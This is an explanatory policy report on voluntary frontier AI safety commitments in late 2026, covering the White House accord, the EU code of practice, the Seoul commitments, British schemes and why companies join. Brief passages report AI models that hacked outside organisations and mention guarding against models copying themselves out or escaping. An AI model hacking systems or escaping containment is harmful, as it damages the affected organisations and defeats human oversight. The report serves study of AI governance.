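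Amodei also called the accord "a start", with more emphasis on what was missing. He had been the most prominent executive arguing for slower development of frontier models. He told reporters that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". In a leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public, which Basu also describes, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so a one-page voluntary accord was unlikely to satisfy the company.

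Huang was more optimistic, seeing no conflict between safety and innovation and describing the developers as "moving together as one" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). But the developers had not all wanted the same thing. Earlier in September, Musk had proposed that rival companies test each other's models before release (Abdullahi, 2026, *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan*). The accord requires an independent evaluator but does not require companies to open their models to competitors.

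Around the time of the signing, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This promise was separate from the accord, and OpenAI would judge for itself when it had met the condition.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, though no court can enforce it. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. But under the accord he had just signed, every company must find an outsider to do something close to that.

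Trump expected the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to deal with people who misuse AI. Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC, the agency with the clearest route to punishing a company that breaks a public promise.

### Supporters and critics

The accord suited an administration that had insisted in September that safety was the companies' job. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said so in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* and suggested that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the government would not serve as a "liability shield" for AI companies. After the signing, Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order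 and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week, some of whom might have faced stricter rules, were delighted with the hands-off approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more measured. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

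Critics objected mainly that nothing compelled the companies to comply. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers were the only way to reduce the risks. He reasoned that companies gain from moving quickly while the public bears much of the harm if something goes wrong, so their own controls will tend to be weaker than the public would choose. An auditor does not change that if the company can ignore the findings.

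Two weeks before the signing, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, had reached a similar conclusion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*. He accepted voluntary commitments as a start but thought real security would need enforceable standards and independent oversight. The accord partly provides independent oversight through its outside auditor but leaves enforceable standards for later. The signatories wrote only that "it may make sense" to turn the four steps into laws and regulations over time.

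In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, before the accord was signed, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the December deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a board of about ten people to police AI safety, and that he would soon name someone to oversee the accord. By mid-October, a White House AI task force had formally adopted its charter, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The government calls the task force the Super Intelligence Force.

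Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. In 2025, Trump had appointed Michael to run research and engineering at the Pentagon, Kupor to head the federal personnel office, and Ferguson to chair the FTC.

The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still described the accord as "nonbinding". The White House published the list that evening on X, and Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, sets it out:

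| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

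The accord's deadlines, such as the one for hiring an auditor by 31 December, make it easier to check than the looser promises of 2023. If the FTC ever treated a broken commitment as deception, it could prove a missed deadline more easily than a lack of effort.

But the list is weaker than the accord in two places. In September the companies agreed that the internal team would check whether the controls were working. By December its job had become to monitor model safety, which could mean running the controls itself, and the team could then be checking its own work. The accord also has the board committee oversee the whole system. The December promise is only to "aim" to hold a committee meeting by the end of January, so a company could still claim to have kept it if the committee never met.

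The order of the deadlines is also odd, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The early start could be useful if the auditor spends January learning how the company works, but less so if the auditor helps write the standards and then has to judge their quality.

### What the companies left open

The scope of the audit is still undefined. An auditor might spend months attacking a company's most capable unreleased models, or a few days reading its policies and interviewing staff, and either could count as an independent assessment of the controls. The accord also allows for an "auditor or evaluator". An auditor usually checks whether an organisation follows its procedures, while an evaluator of AI models usually tests what the models do. The accord uses the word "independent" but sets no test for it, such as a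 limit on other paid work for the same company.

The minimum standards are "internal", so each of the six companies could write its own. Two companies might then both pass their audits with very different levels of protection. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could make their internal standards more alike. Common standards would make the audits comparable, but the companies would still be setting the standards they are audited against.

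Stan points out that the audits have no finish date. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December will have met its deadline even if the auditor doesn't report until 2028. By then the company may have replaced the models the auditor examined. Meta's Muse Spark models became much better at hacking in three months, so an audit that takes a year could describe controls built for a far weaker model.

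The companies also did not promise to publish the results. Under the four layers, the auditor reports to the board committee, and neither the public nor the Super Intelligence Force has a right to see the report. The roadmap for technical controls is the only item on the December list that companies must "announce", so it will probably be the first thing outsiders can judge.

The accord contains no penalties. The companies promised to fix the problems their auditors find, but they set no deadline and did not agree to delay a model's release until they had fixed the problems.

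## Why do companies sign some codes abroad and refuse others?

Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the 2026 accord, but both signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta refused the code in July 2025 but later joined the accord, which its chief executive drafted. The companies' stated reasons suggest that the safety work was seldom the obstacle. Those that refused, signed in part or signed with doubts complained more about legal risk, copyright rules and delay.

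Joining a code also means different things in different places. The EU code helps a company show it is obeying a law. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, are a public pledge. Britain's code on the cyber security of AI has no list of signatories, so a company can ignore it without having to refuse to sign.

### What the EU code requires

Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many tasks. The Safety and Security chapter is only for the few companies whose models carry "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues,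 2025) divides that chapter into ten commitments.

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework. It must look for any systemic risks, and must always consider four: loss of human control, hacking, large-scale manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each of the four, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It describes the protections each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

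For hacking, a company might define one tier as a model that helps a beginner write known kinds of malware, and the next as a model that breaks into well-defended networks by itself. If a new model scores just below the higher tier, the company has to allow a safety margin because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities. The company may develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and assess the risk again.

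As under the NIST framework, the company decides what is acceptable, but a signatory has to defend its decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. By the time the model goes on the market, the company sends the office a report with its reasoning, the relevant test results, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can check the samples for signs that a low score came from a refusal or a software fault instead of a lack of ability. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and delay the full one by up to 15 business days, so customers may have the model for three weeks before officials see the test results.

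Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already assessed or the company searched early and could not find anyone suitable. After release, the company gives independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The security commitment is far more detailed than the promise companies made to the White House in 2023 about model weights. A signatory names the kinds of attacker it intends to withstand. It keeps a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypts the weights, checks the backgrounds of staff who can access them, and runs models in isolated environments so that they cannot copy themselves out. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The commitment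 does not cover a model weaker than one whose weights are already public, and it ends when the company publishes the model's weights.

Signatories also report serious incidents involving their models. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The public learns much less than the AI Office does. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

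### What the law requires without a signature

Article 55 of the AI Act requires all providers of models with systemic risk, whether or not they have signed the code, to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. According to Samwald and colleagues, even full adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met these requirements.

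Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) says that companies that don't sign the code can report their compliance in another way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they have to tell the AI Office what measures they have taken and explain how those measures satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with the code's. A company that rejected the code could therefore still end up justifying its measures against it line by line. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

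Companies can sign only some chapters, but they must then prove compliance in the omitted areas by other means. They can also withdraw at any time. The Commission will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign each new version, so a signature from 2025 does not commit a company to later additions.

### The companies' reasons

OpenAI has described itself as the first US company to sign the EU Code of Practice. Its statement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, presented the code as a continuation of work the company already did, such as publishing a safety framework and reports on its models' abilities and limits. Most of the statement concerned business. OpenAI noted that EU countries were among its largest markets, launched a European version of its programme for working with governments, and said it had applied to join EU-backed data centre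 projects. By its own account, signing required little change in its practices, and it announced the decision alongside an offer to governments it wanted as customers.

Anthropic gave reasons closer to the code's contents. It had argued that the whole industry needed transparency rules, and said the code's safety frameworks would build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. A rule requiring what Anthropic already does would probably burden it less than its rivals, though the company did not make that argument. It also wanted to keep some flexibility, and cited a recent change to its policy that clarified which attackers its security standard covers. The EU code lets each signatory decide which attackers to cover.

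Microsoft said little about why it signed. Before it did, its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but needed to read the documents first. In the extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Smith said Microsoft wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. His comments explain why Microsoft wanted a good relationship with the regulator better than they explain what it thought of the text.

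Google signed all three chapters of the code while warning that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it objected to departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets. The European Commission lists Google as an ordinary signatory, so these reservations did not exempt it from any of the code's commitments.

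Amazon also signed the code but does not appear to have explained its decision publicly. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had complained that the final code was still disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*, but Amazon and Google signed it anyway.

xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company as saying that it "supports AI safety". Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. It still has to meet the Act's requirements on both subjects by other means. xAI's choice is surprising if one expects companies to avoid work, because the transparency chapter mainly provides a form to fill in and the copyright chapter asks for a policy, while the chapter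 xAI accepted requires repeated testing, outside evaluators and expensive security.

On 18 July 2025, Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in a statement that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He shared some European companies' fear that such rules would hold back developers of frontier models and the businesses that build on them.

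Kaplan did not identify the measures he meant, but the complaint has some basis. Article 55 is short and does not mention free access for outside evaluators or a limit on how long a company can delay publishing their findings. The Commission answers that no company has to accept those details, because it can satisfy the Act in another way. That answer is weaker if officials use the code to judge every company, as the gap analysis suggests they might.

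Nvidia is not on the Commission's list and does not appear to have taken a public position on the code.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office had no power to enforce these rules during the code's first year. It can now demand documents, examine models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion. The office has modest resources for using these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

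The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Officials asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The office also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and can be fined if it ignores that too.

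In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, inferred from the requests that the office expects providers by now to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. If he is right, the code has become the standard even for companies that refused to sign it.

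Companies that sign still face questions. In October, Virkkunen discussed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about models that had hacked outside organisations. The subjects she listed match those of the August requests, so these may be the same requests with the recipients now named. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, said the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

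Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches these incidents. The code does cover development before a model goes on the market, and signatories agreed to guard against models escaping. But because the code creates no legal duties of its own, it cannot settle how far the Act extends.

The Commission sent both companies more questions in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The same newsletter describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.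 The Commission does not appear to have fined any of the eight companies under these powers by early December.

### The Seoul commitments

Meta had already promised to do some of what the EU code requires. Sixteen companies, including Meta and six of the other developers covered here, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and Nvidia joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

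The Seoul commitments contain a promise close to the EU code's rule that a company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable, and both texts let the company choose its own thresholds. Under the Seoul commitments, a company publishes how it is carrying out its promises, except for sensitive material, and no regulator has the power to demand the rest. The EU code requires it to send test results and security details to an office that can investigate it under the AI Act. Meta accepted the Seoul commitments but refused the EU code, which suggests that it objected less to setting limits on its models than to giving a regulator a detailed text to hold it to.

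### Britain's cyber security code and testing partnerships

The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Developers should, for example, train staff to recognise threats to AI, keep track of their models and data, check their suppliers, test systems before release, provide security updates, and safely delete data and models when retiring a system. These principles mostly concern attacks on AI systems. Unlike the EU code and the Seoul commitments, they do not call for a company to decide whether its model would be too dangerous for customers to use.

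ETSI, a European standards body, turned the British code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Buyers can cite a standard in their contracts, so a hospital could require a chatbot supplier to meet EN 304 223 instead of drafting its own list of protections.

In the government's 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by an international standard. That figure does not show what individual AI developers thought, and supporting a code is much easier than providing evidence of compliance. None of the eight developers appears to have publicly declared that its models conform to the code or the standard. They may follow many of the principles anyway, since most are ordinary good cybersecurity practice.

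Companies' dealings with UK AISI have been more visible. When Britain renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. OpenAI signed one with the government in July 2025 that included sharing more technical information with the institute. Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to joint research on subjects such as monitoring the reasoning that models write before they answer. Microsoft's May 2026 agreement covers testing as well as research.

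None of these partnerships lets the institute block a release. They also tend to come with other government business. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI covered the use of AI in public services, and OpenAI's also covered investment in data centres. For a company that hopes to sell to the British government, cooperating with the government's testers is an easy way to build trust.

### Which explanations fit the pattern

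In the table, "declined" means a public refusal. "No public position" means a company has not publicly joined and has given no clear reason.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code | CAISI testing | UK AISI partnership | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Anthropic | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined |
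| Google | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Microsoft | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined | No public position |
| Meta | Joined | Joined | Declined | Unclear; hoped to sign in June 2026 | No public position | Joined |
| xAI | No public position | Joined | Joined in part | Joined | No public position | Joined |
| Amazon | Joined | Joined | Joined | No public position | No public position | No public position |
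| Nvidia | Joined | Joined | No public position | No public position | No public position | Joined |

The companies' own statements best support legal exposure as the explanation. Meta cited it directly, and Google and xAI both objected to how the code treats copyright, over which AI developers face lawsuits. Legal exposure also explains why all eight companies signed the Seoul commitments, which no regulator enforces. But the Act still binds Meta, so refusing the code at most let it avoid endorsing the Commission's detailed reading of that law.

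Meta's practice of publishing model weights may not fully explain its refusal. Kaplan's reported statement did not mention open models, and Mistral AI, a French developer known for releasing weights, signed the code. Parts of the code do fit open models badly, because a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and its safeguards must withstand attackers who retrain the model to remove them. However, the code's security commitment stops applying once the weights are public.

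The explanation has become weaker since 2025, because Meta no longer publishes the weights of every model. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had not said whether it would release the weights of Muse Wonder, and that the decision would affect how it files in Europe. Releasing them might not help Meta much, because the Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models, as *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out about an earlier Muse model.

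Cost explains less about which codes companies sign. Google worried about slow approvals, which cost money, and CCIA Europe thought the code was disproportionate. But xAI signed the chapter that requires the most work and skipped the easier ones, and all eight companies can afford compliance staff. Cost probably matters more to the small developers for whom OpenAI requested simpler rules.

Relations with governments help to explain why companies sign, though not why they refuse. OpenAI tied its signature to European expansion, and Microsoft valued direct contact with the AI Office. The American government, however, accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Meta's refusal matched Washington's position, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed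 the full code despite it.

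## What do companies gain by joining?

The best-documented gains from joining a voluntary scheme are contact with the officials who write the rules and free help in finding security flaws. Companies may also win customers, contracts or early partners, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. In 2025 OpenAI twice asked for a more valuable benefit, relief from state laws, in return for cooperating with other authorities, but it does not appear to have received it on those terms.

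In the table, a gain is "documented" if an official text, a news report or a company's own account shows it, and "inferred" if the mechanism makes sense but nobody has shown it working.

| Possible gain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reputation with customers and investors | Inferred |
| A hand in writing the standard | Documented, though companies that had not joined also had influence |
| Early knowledge of tests and threats | Documented for flaws in a company's own products, inferred for classified threats |
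| Influence over who gets early access | Documented in the June 2026 order, but its commercial value is inferred |
| Government contracts | Documented as a request by OpenAI, inferred as a result |
| Simpler proof of compliance in the EU | Documented, but the size of the saving is unknown |
| Relief from state law | Documented as a request by OpenAI, not as a result |

### Reputation with customers and investors

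A hospital choosing between two AI models has no practical way to test them for dangerous capabilities, so it might treat a government review as a sign of quality. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that officials could attract companies to the June 2026 framework by letting them say their models had completed its security review. In August, officials told companies about plans for a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

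Investors might care more about lawsuits. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that a voluntary scheme with many members tends to become a standard of care, the level of caution courts expect of a reasonable company. If someone sued a developer over a cyber-attack, the developer could then cite its participation as evidence it had been careful.

Governments have run voluntary environmental schemes for decades, and research on why firms join them gives some reason to doubt that a better image with customers is a large benefit. *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2017) lists a greener image with customers among the gains, along with lighter regulation and a head start in new skills. But in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003), the economist Thomas Lyon judged the role of green marketing to be modest and thought firms profited mainly from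 the chance to influence regulation.

AI could be different, because a hospital has more at stake in its AI supplier's security than a shopper has in greener packaging. But the gain is speculative until someone shows that an AI company won a customer or investor by joining.

### A hand in writing the standard

In the June 2026 order, Trump told officials to design the framework "with AI developers". Companies had already influenced the order. On 19 May, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, the smaller developer Reflection AI and others on the plan, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026).

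The draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and Trump settled on a maximum of 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026), citing a Politico report, said that Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks had opposed the draft before Trump postponed the signing, while OpenAI supported it.

The shorter window was a limited gain for the companies. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called it "a minor win" and said the signed order was substantially the same as earlier drafts. The government still decides which models the framework covers and helps decide who gets early access to them.

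Joining also does not fully explain companies' influence. Meta had not agreed to CAISI testing when Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the draft, and he later drafted the 2026 accord. A company whose chief executive can reach the president may not need to join anything to be heard. Joining probably matters more to a developer without that access, because regular contact with government testers lets its staff argue about the testers' methods.

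### Early knowledge of tests and threats

The threshold for a covered frontier model is secret, but a company that joins can at least ask officials whether a particular model meets it. Developers want to know months in advance because a review could affect the launch date, and Axios reported that companies were seeking this clarity while their models were still under development. Ropes & Gray pointed out that the public will have no chance to comment on the threshold, although federal agencies usually allow comment when they set a standard.

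Companies also want to know what attackers are planning. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked the government to give AI companies "classified threat intelligence" on dangers such as Chinese economic espionage. A developer that knew which of its data centres a foreign agency was targeting could protect that one first. The clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump ordered in June 2026 might offer something similar, and Ropes & Gray thought participants could find its information valuable. Neither document shows that a company has received such intelligence by joining.

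### Influence over who gets early access

A developer could benefit commercially from helping to choose the trusted partners under the June 2026 order. A large bank that spends two months building its defences around one company's model may be reluctant to switch when a rival's comes out. Ropes & Gray expected the arrangement might create tiers of customers, with some getting the most capable models first.

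About 100 organisations had early access by August 2026, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. She feared that researchers and smaller firms would never be able to negotiate for a place. Axios reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

However, a developer outside the framework can choose its early customers alone, so joining means sharing that decision. BGR lists this sharing among the parts of the order that the industry complained about. The gain is clearest for a developer that wants officials' agreement before it gives anyone a model with strong hacking abilities.

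### Government contracts

In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI asked the government to reward voluntary participants with "glide paths" to federal contracts, including national security work.

A year later, in March 2026, CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says that CAISI will help develop ways to measure models' performance and security. The work supports USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems.

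A developer whose models CAISI has tested may understand what federal buyers will measure. But NIST offered no preference to companies with testing agreements, so the idea that joining helps a company win contracts is an inference.

### Simpler proof of compliance in Europe

The European Commission has promised a lighter burden to companies that sign the EU code. This is the only gain on the list that a government has openly offered in return for a signature.

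The Commission has not quantified how much companies save by signing, and OpenAI and Anthropic still had to answer its questions about hacking incidents in 2026. OpenAI had also hoped to use its signature as proof of compliance in California.

### OpenAI's requests for relief from state law

The central proposal in OpenAI's March 2025 submission was that AI companies would voluntarily give the federal government access to their models and share what they had learned, in exchange for protection from state rules. Lehane counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year and argued that the resulting patchwork of laws could slow American companies. He added that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, and that this would help China catch up.

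The Commerce Department would run the arrangement, perhaps by remodelling the US AI Safety Institute. Companies would have a single "front door" to the federal government, where large developers and start-ups could have their models tested on secure federal premises. In return, participants would get protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models, which federal law would preempt (override). Lehane cited SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, as an example of such a rule.

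The submission acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress. The Commerce Department could have set up the testing by itself, but it could not have granted preemption, the main reward for joining.

Insurance Journal (2025) described OpenAI's proposal as relief for AI companies "big and small" in return for voluntary access to their models. Other commenters also wanted preemption, which Just Security found to be a common theme in the comments that companies, research groups and others sent to the White House.

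Five months later OpenAI proposed a similar idea to California, which could adopt it without Congress. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat some frontier developers as already compliant with its requirements. A developer would qualify if it had signed the EU code or a similar framework, or had made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had a CAISI agreement and had just announced that it would sign the code, so it expected to qualify both ways.

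Lehane mainly argued that state rules would duplicate work that companies were already doing elsewhere. He also argued that a state cannot carry out tests that require secret information or national security expertise, so it should encourage developers to work with agencies that can. Smaller developers would be exempt from rules that large companies could more easily afford. In its public summary of the letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) said 1,000 bills were moving through state legislatures. It compared the danger to that of California's 1970 environmental law, which it said had made housing much harder to build.

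The argument about expertise is strong, because California has no equivalent of the NSA. The proposal's wording is harder to defend, since a developer would count as compliant once it signed a framework or an agreement, even if it didn't then do what it had promised.

The EU code also requires far more than any publicly known term of a CAISI agreement. A developer could therefore have chosen the CAISI route and avoided a state transparency rule without giving Californians comparable information. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blog post by nomadsvagabonds, called the request "regulatory arbitrage", meaning picking whichever regulator is most convenient. The post said the letter's target was SB 53, a California bill, then pending, to set transparency and safety requirements for frontier models.

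*OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy* (Willing, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI still wanted to amend SB 53, a year after it became law. By then the company supported "compatible" state laws that could form the basis of a national framework, with requirements on risk assessment, transparency, incident reporting and cybersecurity. This is a softer position than asking for relief from such laws.

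The federal government started to act against state rules, but without the exchange OpenAI had proposed. In December 2025, Trump told federal agencies to challenge the rules, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a single national standard. Ropes & Gray's account does not describe either step as a reward for joining a voluntary scheme, and a company that refused every request for testing would benefit from them as much as OpenAI.

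### The theory that companies volunteer to forestall a law

Economists have a general explanation for offers like OpenAI's. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) asked whether such agreements help or harm environmental protection. Their companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), models a negotiation between a regulator and a polluting firm, in which the legislature may impose a law if the two fail to agree. With only one firm, there is always some agreement that leaves both sides better off. The firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when the law is more likely, and if the threat is serious enough, it may cut as much as would be best for society.

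*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that firms can prevent a law by cutting pollution voluntarily. Campaigning for a law takes the public time and money, and if firms clean up enough by themselves, the remaining improvement may not be worth a campaign. The paper tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, using the growth of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases when the threat grew.

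Suppose, as an invented example, that a proposed law would cost a company 100 and has a 50% chance of passing. If the company does nothing, its expected cost is 50. Joining a voluntary scheme costs 20 and reduces the law's chance of passing to 10%, which brings the expected cost down to 30 (20 plus 10), so the company joins.

Now suppose the law has only a 15% chance of passing, and joining would reduce that to 5%. The scheme again costs 20, so the company's expected cost is 25 if it joins and 15 if it stays out, and it stays out. Joining is worthwhile only if it costs less than the reduction in the law's probability multiplied by the law's cost. That product is 10 here, compared with 40 in the first case.

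The decision is harder when an industry has several companies, because those that did nothing to prevent a law also benefit if it never passes. Suppose a company's rivals have joined and reduced the chance of the law from 50% to 15%, and that its own membership would reduce it only to 10%. The company expects to pay 15 if it stays out and 30 if it joins. If every company reasons this way, the scheme may never start. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms have an incentive to join even when others free-ride. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, which probably helps, since legislators would notice if one stayed out.

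The theory predicts stronger promises when a law is more likely, which fits parts of the AI record. The 2026 accord, which includes outside audits, came while Congress was considering how to regulate AI and most Americans in a national poll were worried about AI companies. But the accord also followed several cases of AI models breaking into other organisations' systems, which could explain the audits equally well.

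Lyon's work suggests a reason for caution. His 2003 article distinguished schemes that an industry sets up for itself from those that a government sponsors. Chemical manufacturers created their own scheme, Responsible Care, after the Bhopal disaster, when they feared a wave of new rules. He found that American government schemes tend to appear when there is no serious threat of a law. Lyon's *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) had already suggested that these schemes may be weak tools for officials who cannot get anything stronger past political opposition. He also saw a lasting harm, because companies have more reason to fight a bill if they expect a gentle voluntary programme whenever one fails.

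That describes the federal side of AI policy in 2025 and early 2026 fairly well. The Trump administration was hostile to burdensome rules, so the more immediate legal threat came from the states, and OpenAI aimed its offers at state law. The exchange was fragile because if the federal government reduces the threat of state law to 10% for every company, whether or not it has joined, joining costs 20 and can save at most 10.

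Some companies may volunteer because they want a law that also binds their rivals. DuPont, the world's leading producer of CFCs, promised in 1988 to stop making these ozone-destroying chemicals by 1999. Within about two years, governments had agreed to phase them out everywhere. According to Lyon, DuPont gained the most, because it was ahead of its rivals in making substitutes. By making the promise, DuPont also showed regulators that a phase-out was affordable, which was more convincing than lobbying. An AI developer that already pays for a large testing team could gain in the same way from a law that forced its rivals to build one, though no developer has given that as its reason for joining.

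### Does a secret framework favour large companies?

On 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework that officials had written under the June order. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the rest only with the largest companies could strengthen those companies' hold on the market and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its own regulators. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) summarised their complaint as being that everyone else has to "work blind".

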